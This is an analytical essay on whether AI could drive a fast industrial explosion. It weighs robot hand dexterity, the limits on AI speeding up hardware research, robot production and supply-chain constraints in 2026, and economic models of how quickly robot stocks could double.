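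Skilled control can make up for some of a hand's limits. To test their robot hand separately from a robot's arms and software, Shin and Jung mounted a pair on an operator's forearms, next to the operator's own hands, and used gloves to copy the operator's finger movements. Each robot finger had one motor for its three joints and no touch sensor. The operator picked up a phone and plugged in its charger, unpacked and repacked an object, and cut and tied cords. The operator could presumably still feel some of the forces through the forearm mounts, but the test shows that a person can do delicate work with a hand much simpler than a human one.

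### How much industrial work needs a hand?

Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but thinks this hardly matters for an industrial explosion. People can do a lot without full use of their hands. Someone wearing mittens, or using only two fingers, can manage most everyday tasks, though slowly. People with numb fingertips can hold a brimming glass without spilling it, and those with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that open and close with a cable.

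Robots also don't need to hold tools the way people do. A welding torch can be bolted directly to a robot's arm. Automatic screwdrivers detect a crossed thread from the torque, and ultrasonic welders join wires that a person would have to twist together. Often the only job left for a hand is to bring the parts to the machine, which a simple gripper can do.

To estimate how much work would still need a body, Binder starts with the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He uses them to model an economy in which chips and robots have replaced the workers and all production goes toward expanding the economy itself. It would consist mainly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. The calculation leaves out most teachers, waiters and lawyers, because such an economy could build robots without them. Binder then uses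 O*NET, a US database of occupations, to divide the remaining jobs into detailed activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities by what it would take to automate them.

| What the work requires | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
| No body, or the task no longer arises | over half |
| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% |
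| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% |
| Manual work outdoors | about 10.5% |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% |

The last three figures come from multiplying the 33% of labour that needs movement and dexterity by Binder's shares for each kind of manual work. Most of the work that needs no body is paperwork, data collection and coordination. An AI could operate a crane if someone added sensors and connected the AI to the controls. Fixed sensors or a cheap drone could do much of the inspection.

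Factory work is the easiest manual work to automate because engineers can design the building around the robots. Binder's main exception is fitting wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through machines. Equipment already cuts, strips and tapes the wires, but no machine can yet lay a whole harness in place, because cables bend unpredictably and designs vary widely. Cars and robots both contain a lot of wiring, so a robot factory would have this problem on its own assembly line.

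Outdoor work is less predictable, but much of it needs little precision, and machines already supply most of the force. People still tie steel reinforcing bars, join buried pipes and bolt hanging beams into place. Binder imagines a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket, and argues that such machines don't exist because no software could control them until now. He expects roughly humanoid robots to do most installation and repair work. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing unsupported, and a robot could get the same advantage by clamping itself in place.

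Binder guesses that a few per cent of the work would be impossible for today's robots, and that they could do a larger share only awkwardly.

### What the percentages leave out

The share for outdoor work is one of the weakest parts of Binder's case. He says a rigorous analysis would grade each construction task, from those machines have already demonstrated to those that are truly hard, and look for building methods that avoid the hard ones. He relies instead on a general impression that machines could manage the work. About a tenth of all the labour in his self-expanding economy depends on that impression, which is reasonable for digging and lifting but less so for jobs such as joining pipes in a wet trench, which combine force and alignment with poor visibility.

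Counting labour also hides how tasks depend on one another. If a technician spends 90% of a job on diagnosis and records and the rest with one hand inside a machine, automating the 90% would save a great deal of time, but the technician would still have to be there, so the factory could not run without people. Similarly, some of the tasks expected to disappear, such as training and supervising staff, would presumably do so only when no human workers were left.

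Most of the robots for outdoor work don't exist yet, and the calculation leaves out the research and development needed to design them. Binder describes this work as ordinary engineering that could be done while the first factories are being built.

The comparisons with disability are persuasive evidence of what is possible, but weaker evidence about cost. A farmer with a split hook has a human brain, other senses and years of practice, and can feel the pull of the cable that works the hook. An AI might acquire equivalent skill, which would again make this a question of control. But many people with such disabilities also work more slowly than they would with two hands, and an equally slow robot would need to be cheap or work long hours to be worth buying.

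The two sides are closer than they seem. Brooks mainly disputes the claim that humanoids can do existing jobs without anyone changing how the work is done. In his reply about Kim Stenger, he added that people without arms can't do factory jobs "without restructuring them", and Binder proposes restructuring them. Brooks also expects large markets for specialised robot hands. Suction grippers have improved markedly since 2018 and can now pick objects from a jumbled pile much better than hands with jointed fingers can. Shippers helped by choosing plastic bags that suction cups would not tear, which was easier than building a better hand.

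### A loose cable at the back of a cabinet

Suppose a machine stops because a cable has come loose behind a metal flange in its control cabinet. Neither side doubts that a capable AI could read the fault log and work out which connection has failed.

A human technician then reaches past other cables, finds the connector by its shape, squeezes its latch and pulls it out. The technician lines up a replacement and pushes until it clicks. The flange and the technician's own hand block the view throughout. A camera on a robot's wrist would show nothing useful, and the wrist may not fit. The click is a small, sudden change in force, which friction in a highly geared finger could easily hide. A robot would need slim, strong fingers with good touch sensors that survive scraping against metal edges. No hand in the table has all of these, and Binder agrees that repairs by feel in confined spaces are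 probably where automation will lag longest.

He would redesign the equipment so that the job is no longer needed. In a cabinet designed for robots, the electronics would sit in modules that slide out at the front. Metal pins would line up each module as it slid back in, and its plugs would connect by themselves. The robot would only need to pull out the failed module and push in a spare, and another machine could repair the old one on an open workbench. Data centres and aircraft maintenance already rely on swapping parts this way.

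That works for new equipment, but in most fast scenarios the first robot factories are converted car plants, whose cabinets were built for human hands. Their owners would have to replace the cabinets, scrap machines when they failed or keep some technicians. Binder expects a mixture of all three. If a technician is available, a loose cable causes a short delay and costs the factory some wages, but otherwise it could stop a production line until robots had better hands or the factory had new cabinets.

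## How much could AI speed up the design of better robots?

A robot hand that could find and replace the loose connector by feel would need parts that no one has finished developing. A capable AI could do much of the thinking needed to develop them. But hardware researchers also spend time making parts and waiting for test results, which faster thinking alone does not shorten. How soon AI could produce better robots therefore depends on how much time hardware projects spend on these steps and how much AI could reduce it.

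### From an idea to a worn-out fingertip

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying researchers to invent better robot hands through its *Robot Dexterity* programme, which started in 2024 and now has £94 million. The programme's director, Jenny Read, planned for five years of work. *Robotic Dexterity* (Read, 2024) divides the work into seven parts: specifying a task, designing a hand for it, making the components, testing them, checking the whole design in simulation, building the hand and testing it.

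Several of the teams are developing electronic skins, which are thin sheets that measure touch. Inference Magazine describes three kinds. The first uses a new material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. The second is a continuous conducting sheet where changes in voltage show where something is pressing. The third detects changes in a magnetic field.

The table shows one design cycle for a robot skin. "Waiting" covers all the time that depends on physical processes, including people's work in the workshop.

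| Step | What happens | Thinking or waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Engineers choose a way to sense force | Thinking |
| Simulation | A computer calculates how the skin will bend and what it will sense | Mostly thinking |
| Materials | Chemists mix samples, let them set and measure them | Mostly waiting |
| Prototype | A workshop makes the skin and fits it to a hand | Mostly waiting |
| Durability test | The hand grips objects until something fails | Waiting |
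| Redesign | Engineers work out what failed and change it | Thinking |

The design steps depend on each other. Zaki Hussein, founder of the sensor company Touchlab, explains in ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) that a robot skin that is too stiff distorts the force it should measure. But a softer skin still has to be durable. An AI could search for the best compromise in seconds if it knew how each material wears, but someone has to run physical tests to find that out.

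Durability tests are the hardest step to speed up. To last as long as the Sawyer arm that ran for 35,236 hours, a robot hand making one grasp every ten seconds would have to close about 12.7 million times. A test machine that closed it once a second would need almost five months. A hundred hands could make the same total number of grasps in a day and a half, but each would close only 127,000 times, so the test would catch faulty parts but miss slow wear. Engineers can also add heat or weight to make parts fail sooner, but this helps only if the harsher conditions cause the same kind of damage as ordinary use. Checking that requires some slow tests.

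### What ARIA's teams have achieved

Artificial muscles have produced the most striking result so far. Artimus Robotics, working with the University of Bristol, makes soft actuators that combine electrostatic and hydraulic forces. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, Nick Kellaris of Artimus reports that the actuators' force per unit of weight has risen tenfold since the project began, and that the team has built its first robot hand with them. Human researchers did this in about a year, so young hardware can improve quickly even without superintelligence. But a tenfold gain on a weak actuator may still leave it behind a good motor. The company is also still trying to speed up some slow manufacturing steps, and new muscles designed by an AI would have to go through the same steps.

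Other muscle designs also have problems. Inference Magazine describes a rubbery material that contracts when current runs through it but needs a very high voltage. ARIA has closed a project on braided muscles driven by air pressure, while the other hardware projects on its list are still active.

Three more projects aim to reduce the number of gearboxes in a robot. One replaces the gearbox with an arrangement of magnets, another shrinks an existing magnetic actuator that moves in a straight line, and the third uses clutches to share one gearbox among several joints. Magnets suit AI design because engineers can calculate their forces accurately, so an AI could compare thousands of arrangements without building them. But a magnetic shoulder joint also has to be light, durable and easy to manufacture, and those qualities are harder to calculate.

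Touch sensors have moved from the laboratory onto working robot hands. Touchlab fitted its TACTO skin to a hand made by Shadow Robot, and the two companies showed it at a robotics conference in June 2026. The skin kept working through repeated demonstrations by different people, which is a better test than a single laboratory trial but a much weaker one than months of use in a factory. Hussein says tactile sensors often do well in the laboratory but then fall short on durability, repeatability or ease of fitting. A group at the University of Cambridge has developed a miniature fingertip sensor that measures pressure and sideways force, and is now using the ARIA programme to make it ready for practical use.

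Much of the job of getting a sensor to work on a robot hand is thinking. Hussein lists the tasks as mechanical design, electronics, communication, calibration, software and testing. A capable AI could do a large part of this work, so the slow progress from sensor to working hand doesn't show that physical work causes all of the delay.

ARIA's clearest time savings come from simulation. Michelle Lu of the software company Vsim says training a robot to do a task used to take hours but takes minutes on the company's platform. Other ARIA teams are automating design itself. The Basis Research Institute is building an automated design agent, and a group at EPFL, a Swiss university, is working on software that generates designs for robot hands.

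Read wants engineers to design a robot's body and its control software together, as evolution did with animals' bodies and brains. She thinks roboticists too readily conclude that a body is good enough because a person can do a task by teleoperating it. The person's brain may be making up for a bad design, and a better body would need simpler control software. This is a fair warning about such demonstrations, though a very capable AI could make up for a bad design too. Joint design can also save physical work, because engineers don't have to build a skin with more touch sensors if a simulation shows that the extra sensors wouldn't further reduce errors.

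### A limit on the speed-up

A simple formula shows how much faster thinking could help. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up that thinking. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The first term in the brackets is the time spent waiting, which stays the same, and the second is the remaining thinking time. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

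If 60% of a five-year programme is thinking, it involves three years of thinking and two of waiting. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the programme takes 2.3 years. If the thinking becomes instant, the programme still takes two years, which is 2.5 times as fast as before. The 60% is only an illustration, and the table shows how much the speed-up depends on that share.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast | Instant thinking |
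|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.25 years | 3.65 years | 3.5 years |
| 60% | 3.5 years | 2.3 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 2.75 years | 0.95 years | 0.5 years |

In the middle row, going from tenfold to infinitely fast thinking saves less than four months. In this simple model, fast AI therefore provides most of the benefit, and superintelligence adds little more.

Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad adds that better computer hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and energy, and that one slow step among them could hold up the rest. Even with this limit, a tenfold speed-up would turn a decade of hardware research into a year.

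By the same formula, a 60-fold speed-up in simulation training like Vsim's would shorten a five-year project by only about three months if that training took up 5% of the project. Speeding up more of the work would save more time. In Project Fetch, Claude was more than 18 times as fast as the quicker human team at setting up and programming a robot. If AI could do all the thinking in the 60% example at 18 times the human pace, the project would take two years and two months instead of five years.

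Even these figures may be too generous, because engineers often think while they wait for tests. If one of the three years of thinking overlaps with the tests, the programme takes four years before any speed-up. Instant thinking still cuts it to two years, so the speed-up is 2 instead of 2.5.

### Fewer rounds and shorter waits

The formula's main weakness is that it holds waiting time fixed, although a better researcher would also need fewer tests. Suppose the five-year programme consists of ten six-month rounds, each with 3.6 months of thinking, 1.4 months of making a prototype and one month of testing it. If AI made the thinking instant, the ten rounds would take 24 months. If it also chose experiments well enough to need only five rounds, they would take 12 months. If faster workshops then halved the time needed to make each prototype, the total would fall to 8.5 months. That is about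 seven times as fast as the original programme, compared with the formula's apparent maximum of 2.5 times.

Building several prototypes at once can also reduce the number of test rounds. If each design has a 10% chance of passing its test, a team that tests one at a time will need ten rounds on average. A team that tests twenty at once has an 88% chance of at least one success in the first round. This assumes that the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If all twenty use the same glue and the glue fails, the team learns only what one prototype would have shown, despite paying for twenty.

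Copies of one AI could easily make that kind of mistake because they share the same biases (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones, but today's AIs are less varied.

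Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, also explains why more researchers cannot always speed up hardware work. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and each attempt depends on the last. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work on a problem. Better tools raise the limit, and AI can help to make them. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to explosive technological progress, but he thinks forecasts of when this will happen leave out the limit.

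Some delays can be fixed without new technology. Shadow Robot's director, Rich Walker, says it helped that Touchlab was close enough for the two teams to work through successive versions together. A company that put its designers, workshop and test machines in one building, and kept work going day and night, would save weeks of shipping and queuing. AI could organise this well, though the company would still have to pay for the equipment and find people to operate it until robots could do so.

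AI might also find ways to make a difficult invention unnecessary. Touchlab used an AI model to help a robot hold a piece of melting ice, and Hussein concluded that robots may not always need elaborate sensors or very frequent readings to detect slips. The short life of robot skin might have a similar workaround. If a fingertip cost $15 and lasted eight hours, replacements would cost just under $2 an hour per finger. A robot that could change its own fingertips might be worth using long before anyone invented a skin that lasts for years.

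### Can thought replace experiment?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears in February 2045 and predicts that not much will happen the next day. He argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Similarly, scientists can't work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research. They need experiments, many of which take months or years because living things grow at their own pace.

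Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, applies the argument to simulation. A model can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and researchers also need time to check against reality that what they left out doesn't matter.

Kelly's argument is a good one against overnight change, but it is weaker against scenarios where robots take a year or more to arrive, and Kelly expects AI to speed up science. His main examples also come from biology and particle physics, where experiments are unusually slow or expensive. A machine can open and close a robot finger at ten times its working pace, whereas researchers can't make a mouse age ten times as fast without changing what they are studying.

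Simulations can also leave out a lot and still be useful, as when they are used to teach robots to walk. Kelly's objection therefore applies much more to fingertips, where touch and wear are hard to simulate, than to legs.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly and the people Kelly criticises. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are little use once it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He names hardware and materials science among the fields where the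 speed of the outside world matters.

Designing robot hardware takes workshops and test machines as well as designers, so a sudden supply of brilliant designers would soon be waiting for equipment. But Amodei thinks intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around such limits, for example by inventing faster experiments or better instruments. The limits would then loosen over time, which the formula cannot show because it keeps them constant.

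Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, biology could produce major discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that important discoveries often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Such a delay suggests that a lack of ideas, rather than a lack of experiments, was holding the field back.

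He does not apply this test to robots, where the evidence is mixed. Engineers might have discovered sooner, by thinking harder, that cameras can replace force sensors in some household tasks. But when a silicone fingertip falls apart after a few thousand grasps, researchers already know what is wrong and need a material that lasts.

Binder also replies to thinkism that most of the remaining work is engineering, not new science. Factories could start with robots of roughly the right strength and dexterity, see where they fail and improve the next batch. The AIs operating the robots could report exactly what went wrong. Binder expects this to happen while companies build up production, so if each takes three years, the research would add no time to the total.

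This is convincing for machines that combine familiar parts, such as a lift with robot arms on it, but less so for hands that work by feel. Engineers know how to make strong arms and weatherproof joints, and a clumsy first version of the lift could still move steel. For hands, ARIA's teams are developing new conducting materials and artificial muscles, and discoveries in materials science are harder to schedule than the design of a lift. Binder can accept that uncertainty because people could, for some time, do the small share of work that he thinks today's robots can't. A forecast that robots will completely replace people within a year or two also depends on the harder research going quickly.

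Existing projects are a poor guide to how much effort a richer society would put into designing robots. ARIA's whole programme has £94 million, while the fictional company in *AI 2027* could pay for thousands of workshops. That much money would relieve much of the queuing, but it wouldn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for glue to set.

### Could AI bypass robots altogether?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, has suggested that AI might not need better conventional robots to become "self-sufficient AI", her term for AI systems and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. In the Asterisk debate, she says the first such system might instead use technology closer to biology. In her scenario, superintelligent AI in a data centre would direct people and robots through laboratory research until they had made tiny, partly biological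 machines that copy themselves.

The case for this route starts with living cells. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a gram of algae would become more than a thousand tonnes in a month if light, space and raw materials did not run out. Inside each cell, structures called ribosomes build proteins from instructions copied from the cell's genes, so an AI that could write new instructions would have a working factory from the start.

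Ribosomes can also make hard materials indirectly, for example by making proteins that help assemble bone. The supplement argues that designers could go well beyond what evolution has produced, because evolution can only make small changes that are immediately useful. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck and back up because it developed from a shorter nerve in fish, a detour that an engineer would remove. Proteins also hold their shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in metal or diamond, so stronger designs are possible.

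Cells show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but they are weaker evidence that such machines could replace robots. An alga only has to make another alga, and ribosomes are general-purpose builders only of biological materials. Machines that replaced robots would have to make the chips, cables and power stations that an industrial economy needs.

The supplement says that an AI would have to run some physical experiments but predicts that they would slow a superintelligence very little. It assumes that such an AI could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. During a one-day test, it could do 27 years' worth of thinking, so it would presumably choose each test extremely well. But a hundred one-day experiments, each depending on the last, would still take more than three months, and a thousand would take almost three years. Amodei notes that growing cells can take days or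 even weeks, and that there is no obvious way to speed this up.

The number of experiments an AI would need depends largely on how well it could simulate the machines. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay by a sceptic, argues that scientists still model many complex physical systems by fitting equations to experimental results instead of deriving them from basic physics. AI could improve the simulations, but according to the essay, it is extremely unlikely that anyone could simulate a complex nanomachine outright. Starting from existing cells avoids part of the problem, since they already copy themselves, but someone would still have to get large numbers of them to do useful work together.

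Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, grants in the Asterisk debate that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do it, but thinks this could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are far from building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Lee bases his forecast on how slowly people have developed physical technology, which may be weak evidence of how long an AI thousands of times as fast would take. Cotra replies that a very low probability for the molecular route is hard to justify.

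Her own expectations do not depend on it. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks that within perhaps another year or two, AI could control enough physical machinery to make more of itself, with people helping to build the first machines, though she is very unsure how hard this would be. That path uses ordinary actuators, which engineers already know how to make, fit and test, whereas AI would first have to develop many of the tools for making, fitting and testing molecular machines.

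## How fast could robots be built and multiply?

Even the best robot design can't change the physical economy until factories have built a great many copies. An industrial explosion would require production to rise quickly from today's low level. It would also require a short robot doubling time, which is the time the world's stock of robots and other automated machinery takes to double.

### Robot production in 2026

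Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). By the end of 2028, the factories in *AI 2027* make robots at nearly 190 times that third-quarter rate, although their total includes other kinds of robot.

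Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH, shipped about 75% of all humanoids in the third quarter. South China Morning Post's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 shipments by Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics at roughly 150 each. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) traces the numbers for Figure and Agility to the prospectus of Unitree, a competitor. But Fortune (2026) cites a similar estimate from the research firm Omdia, of a few hundred or fewer each for Figure and Tesla.

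Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had doubled every six months since 2022. It doubts that this trend is reliable, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of around 60,000 in 2026 and half a million by 2030 (GDN Online, 2026). Growth would then continue at the recent pace for one more year before slowing to a doubling about every 16 months.

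Industrial robots are far more common, but their number is growing far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million working in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, their number would double in about eight years. Growth may be picking up in China. 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026) reports that production of industrial robots there rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026.

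Small humanoids are already cheap. VnExpress' *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* gives prices of about $6,000 for Unitree's entry-level model, $14,000 for a scaled-down AgiBot and $1,380 for Bumi, a 94-centimetre robot from Noetix. None of these could do a builder's job. Of the larger robots, 1X's NEO costs $20,000, and Elon Musk has said that Optimus could cost $20,000 to $30,000.

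Tesla's record is a good reason to discount announced targets. In January 2025 Musk said the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he spoke of several hundred, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). In September 2026 suppliers reported that Tesla would reach 1,000 robots a week by the end of that month. In October Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont, California, but it did not disclose output or orders.

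Tesla's Fremont line has a planned capacity of a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate, and to deliver robots to other companies only around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the AI, the hands and the robot's durability. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports Musk saying that the weakest link in the supply chain will determine how many robots Tesla can make.

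### Gearboxes, screws and factory space

Epoch AI compared the world's output of each major component with the number that a humanoid needs, to find which parts would limit the whole industry first. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are no obstacle, and factories already make bearings by the tens of billions. Precision gearboxes are the tightest limit. A typical humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the hips, and the world makes about 3 million a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if none go to other uses. Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push, would run out at about 1.5 million humanoids.

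IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* estimates more roughly that a humanoid needs about as many parts as four industrial arms. Factories installed around 500,000 industrial robots in 2023, so the same supply chain could have supported 125,000 humanoids. Both estimates are well above current production, so the supply of parts isn't what limits production today.

Better hands would lower the limit. Epoch says that Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and that hands this complex could triple the number of gearboxes per robot. The limit would then fall to around 170,000 robots a year. Compact, powerful motors also use rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China, so export controls could hold back Western robot makers even if the world had enough magnets.

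Suppliers can expand, though. Gearboxes need to be accurate only to micrometres, while advanced chips need nanometre accuracy and clean rooms. Epoch thinks a surge in demand could raise gearbox output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* similarly says that the makers of many critical parts are at an early stage and will have more reason to invest as demand grows.

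New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China when funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. An existing American car plant, however, can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would be a large but not unprecedented industry, requiring about as much floor space as 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

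Given these limits, Epoch estimates how quickly production could grow if demand exploded at the end of 2027. It considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, factories are making 12 million robots a year two years earlier. Epoch assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion, and it leaves out any help from robots in building more robots.

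### Can robots pay for more robots within a year?

Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar try to estimate how much that help would matter. They expect AI-directed human workers to raise output roughly tenfold first, within a few years. In the studies they cite, workers far above the average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker, and firms well above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.

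The gains from better workers and better-run firms probably overlap, since good workers are part of what makes a firm well run. Existing machines also limit output. Figures in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) imply that running existing equipment every hour of the week would only about double American industry's output. The rest of a tenfold rise would have to come from more output per machine-hour or from new machines, which take time to build. A two- to fourfold rise in the first few years seems easier to defend than a tenfold one.

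These gains happen once, but robots that build robots could keep multiplying. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

One way is to ask how quickly factories produce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. Dividing the capital by the yearly value added gives

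5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar print this formula upside down and write billions where they must mean trillions, but their two-year result is correct. They then lengthen the doubling time a little because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The ratio also ignores human labour, which is roughly half the cost of new capital, but they expect robots to be cheaper and to make up for their cost by working day and night. They think superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

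Even the unadjusted two-year figure leaves out compounding, which would shorten the doubling time. Two years is the time today's factories would take to build new factories worth as much as themselves. If each new factory immediately started helping to build more, the stock would double in 69% of that time, or about 17 months. Wear and construction delays lengthen the doubling time again.

The other estimate asks how long a humanoid would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock could do three times as much, and if AI directs it as well as the best workers, perhaps twice as much again. It would therefore earn $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in

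$100,000 / $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think this is too simple. The price of a robot today includes a small share of the cost of its factory, which the owner might recover over ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in that year, making the share ten times as large. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, when the share is only five times as large and a robot earns 4.8 times as much as it would in five months. (They say six times, but the error makes little difference because the factory is only part of the robot's cost.) Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve the doubling time to one year.

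They rightly put less weight on this method because it relies on today's prices. A single robot could earn $240,000 and buy parts from an economy full of human suppliers. But if millions of robots did the same, wages would fall and parts would become more expensive. The calculation shows that the first owners would make enormous profits, which is a reason to expect heavy investment. It doesn't show how fast the suppliers could grow.

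The note gives inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time. The main text and Forethought's own summary put it at about a year, while the appendix concludes with "a few years". A year or two fits the note's arithmetic best. For comparison, according to the note, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled in about two years, with people doing the work.

### Experience curves

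Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. An experience curve describes the observed pattern in which a product's cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction r, then after n doublings

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ.

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) uses a 20% fall in cost per doubling of production, the rate for solar power. At that rate, ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would reduce the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $11,000, close to the cost of making a car.

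If a robot takes half as much labour and equipment to make, the same robots and factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots, so they look at other industries. Costs in hardware industries halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, and in energy industries after 2 to 10. They expect robot costs to halve after 1 to 5 doublings.

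The table shows what that range would mean if the first doubling took one year and doubling times then fell in proportion to cost.

| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Time for robots to multiply a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| Cost never falls | 10 years |

So learning matters a great deal, but mostly after the first few doublings. It also has to happen throughout the economy. If robots became ten times cheaper and power stations did not, power stations would limit the speed of growth, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. A superintelligence might learn more from each robot than human engineers do. If it learned ten times as much, it would in effect start a little over three doublings further along the curve, but the curve wouldn't necessarily be steeper from then on.

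Experience curves must flatten at some point. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids as efficient as a human body, about a billion times as many as factories had made by 2025. Extending the curves that far gives a final doubling time of a few days with slow learning, a few hours with middling learning and less than a second with fast learning, which is too short to build a factory.

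Davidson and Hadshar therefore use animals to estimate a limit on how fast robots could multiply. In good conditions, a pair of fruit flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours. Rats can double in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and build complicated bodies, so they estimate that robots might eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. The comparison shows that complex things can physically copy themselves that quickly, but it is a poor guide to industry because a fly grows from food that other organisms have made, whereas an industrial economy has to mine, refine and assemble nearly everything it uses.

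### Binder's maximum growth rate

A better estimate has to include all those suppliers, which input-output tables track. The tables might record how much electricity and ore go into each dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

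Binder combines the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, with data on the equipment and buildings that each industry uses. He then applies a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In such an economy, all industries grow at the same rate g, and

(I − A − D)v = gBv.

Here v lists how much each industry produces in a year, and Iv is that same output. Av is what the industries use up in production, and Dv replaces whatever wears out, so the left side is the output left over for expansion. Bv is all the capital the industries need, so the right side is the new capital required to grow at rate g. The largest g that balances the two sides is the maximum growth rate, and the v that goes with it is the mix of industries that achieves it.

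Suppose an economy has two industries, one making machines and the other generating electricity, and nothing wears out. Making $100 of machines a year takes $100 of machinery and $20 of electricity, and generating that electricity takes another $80 of machinery. The economy then needs $180 of machinery to produce $100 of new machinery a year, so it can grow at 100/180, or 56% a year, and double in 1.25 years. Even if the machine factories needed almost no machinery themselves, the power stations would still need their $80, so growth could not exceed 125% a year.

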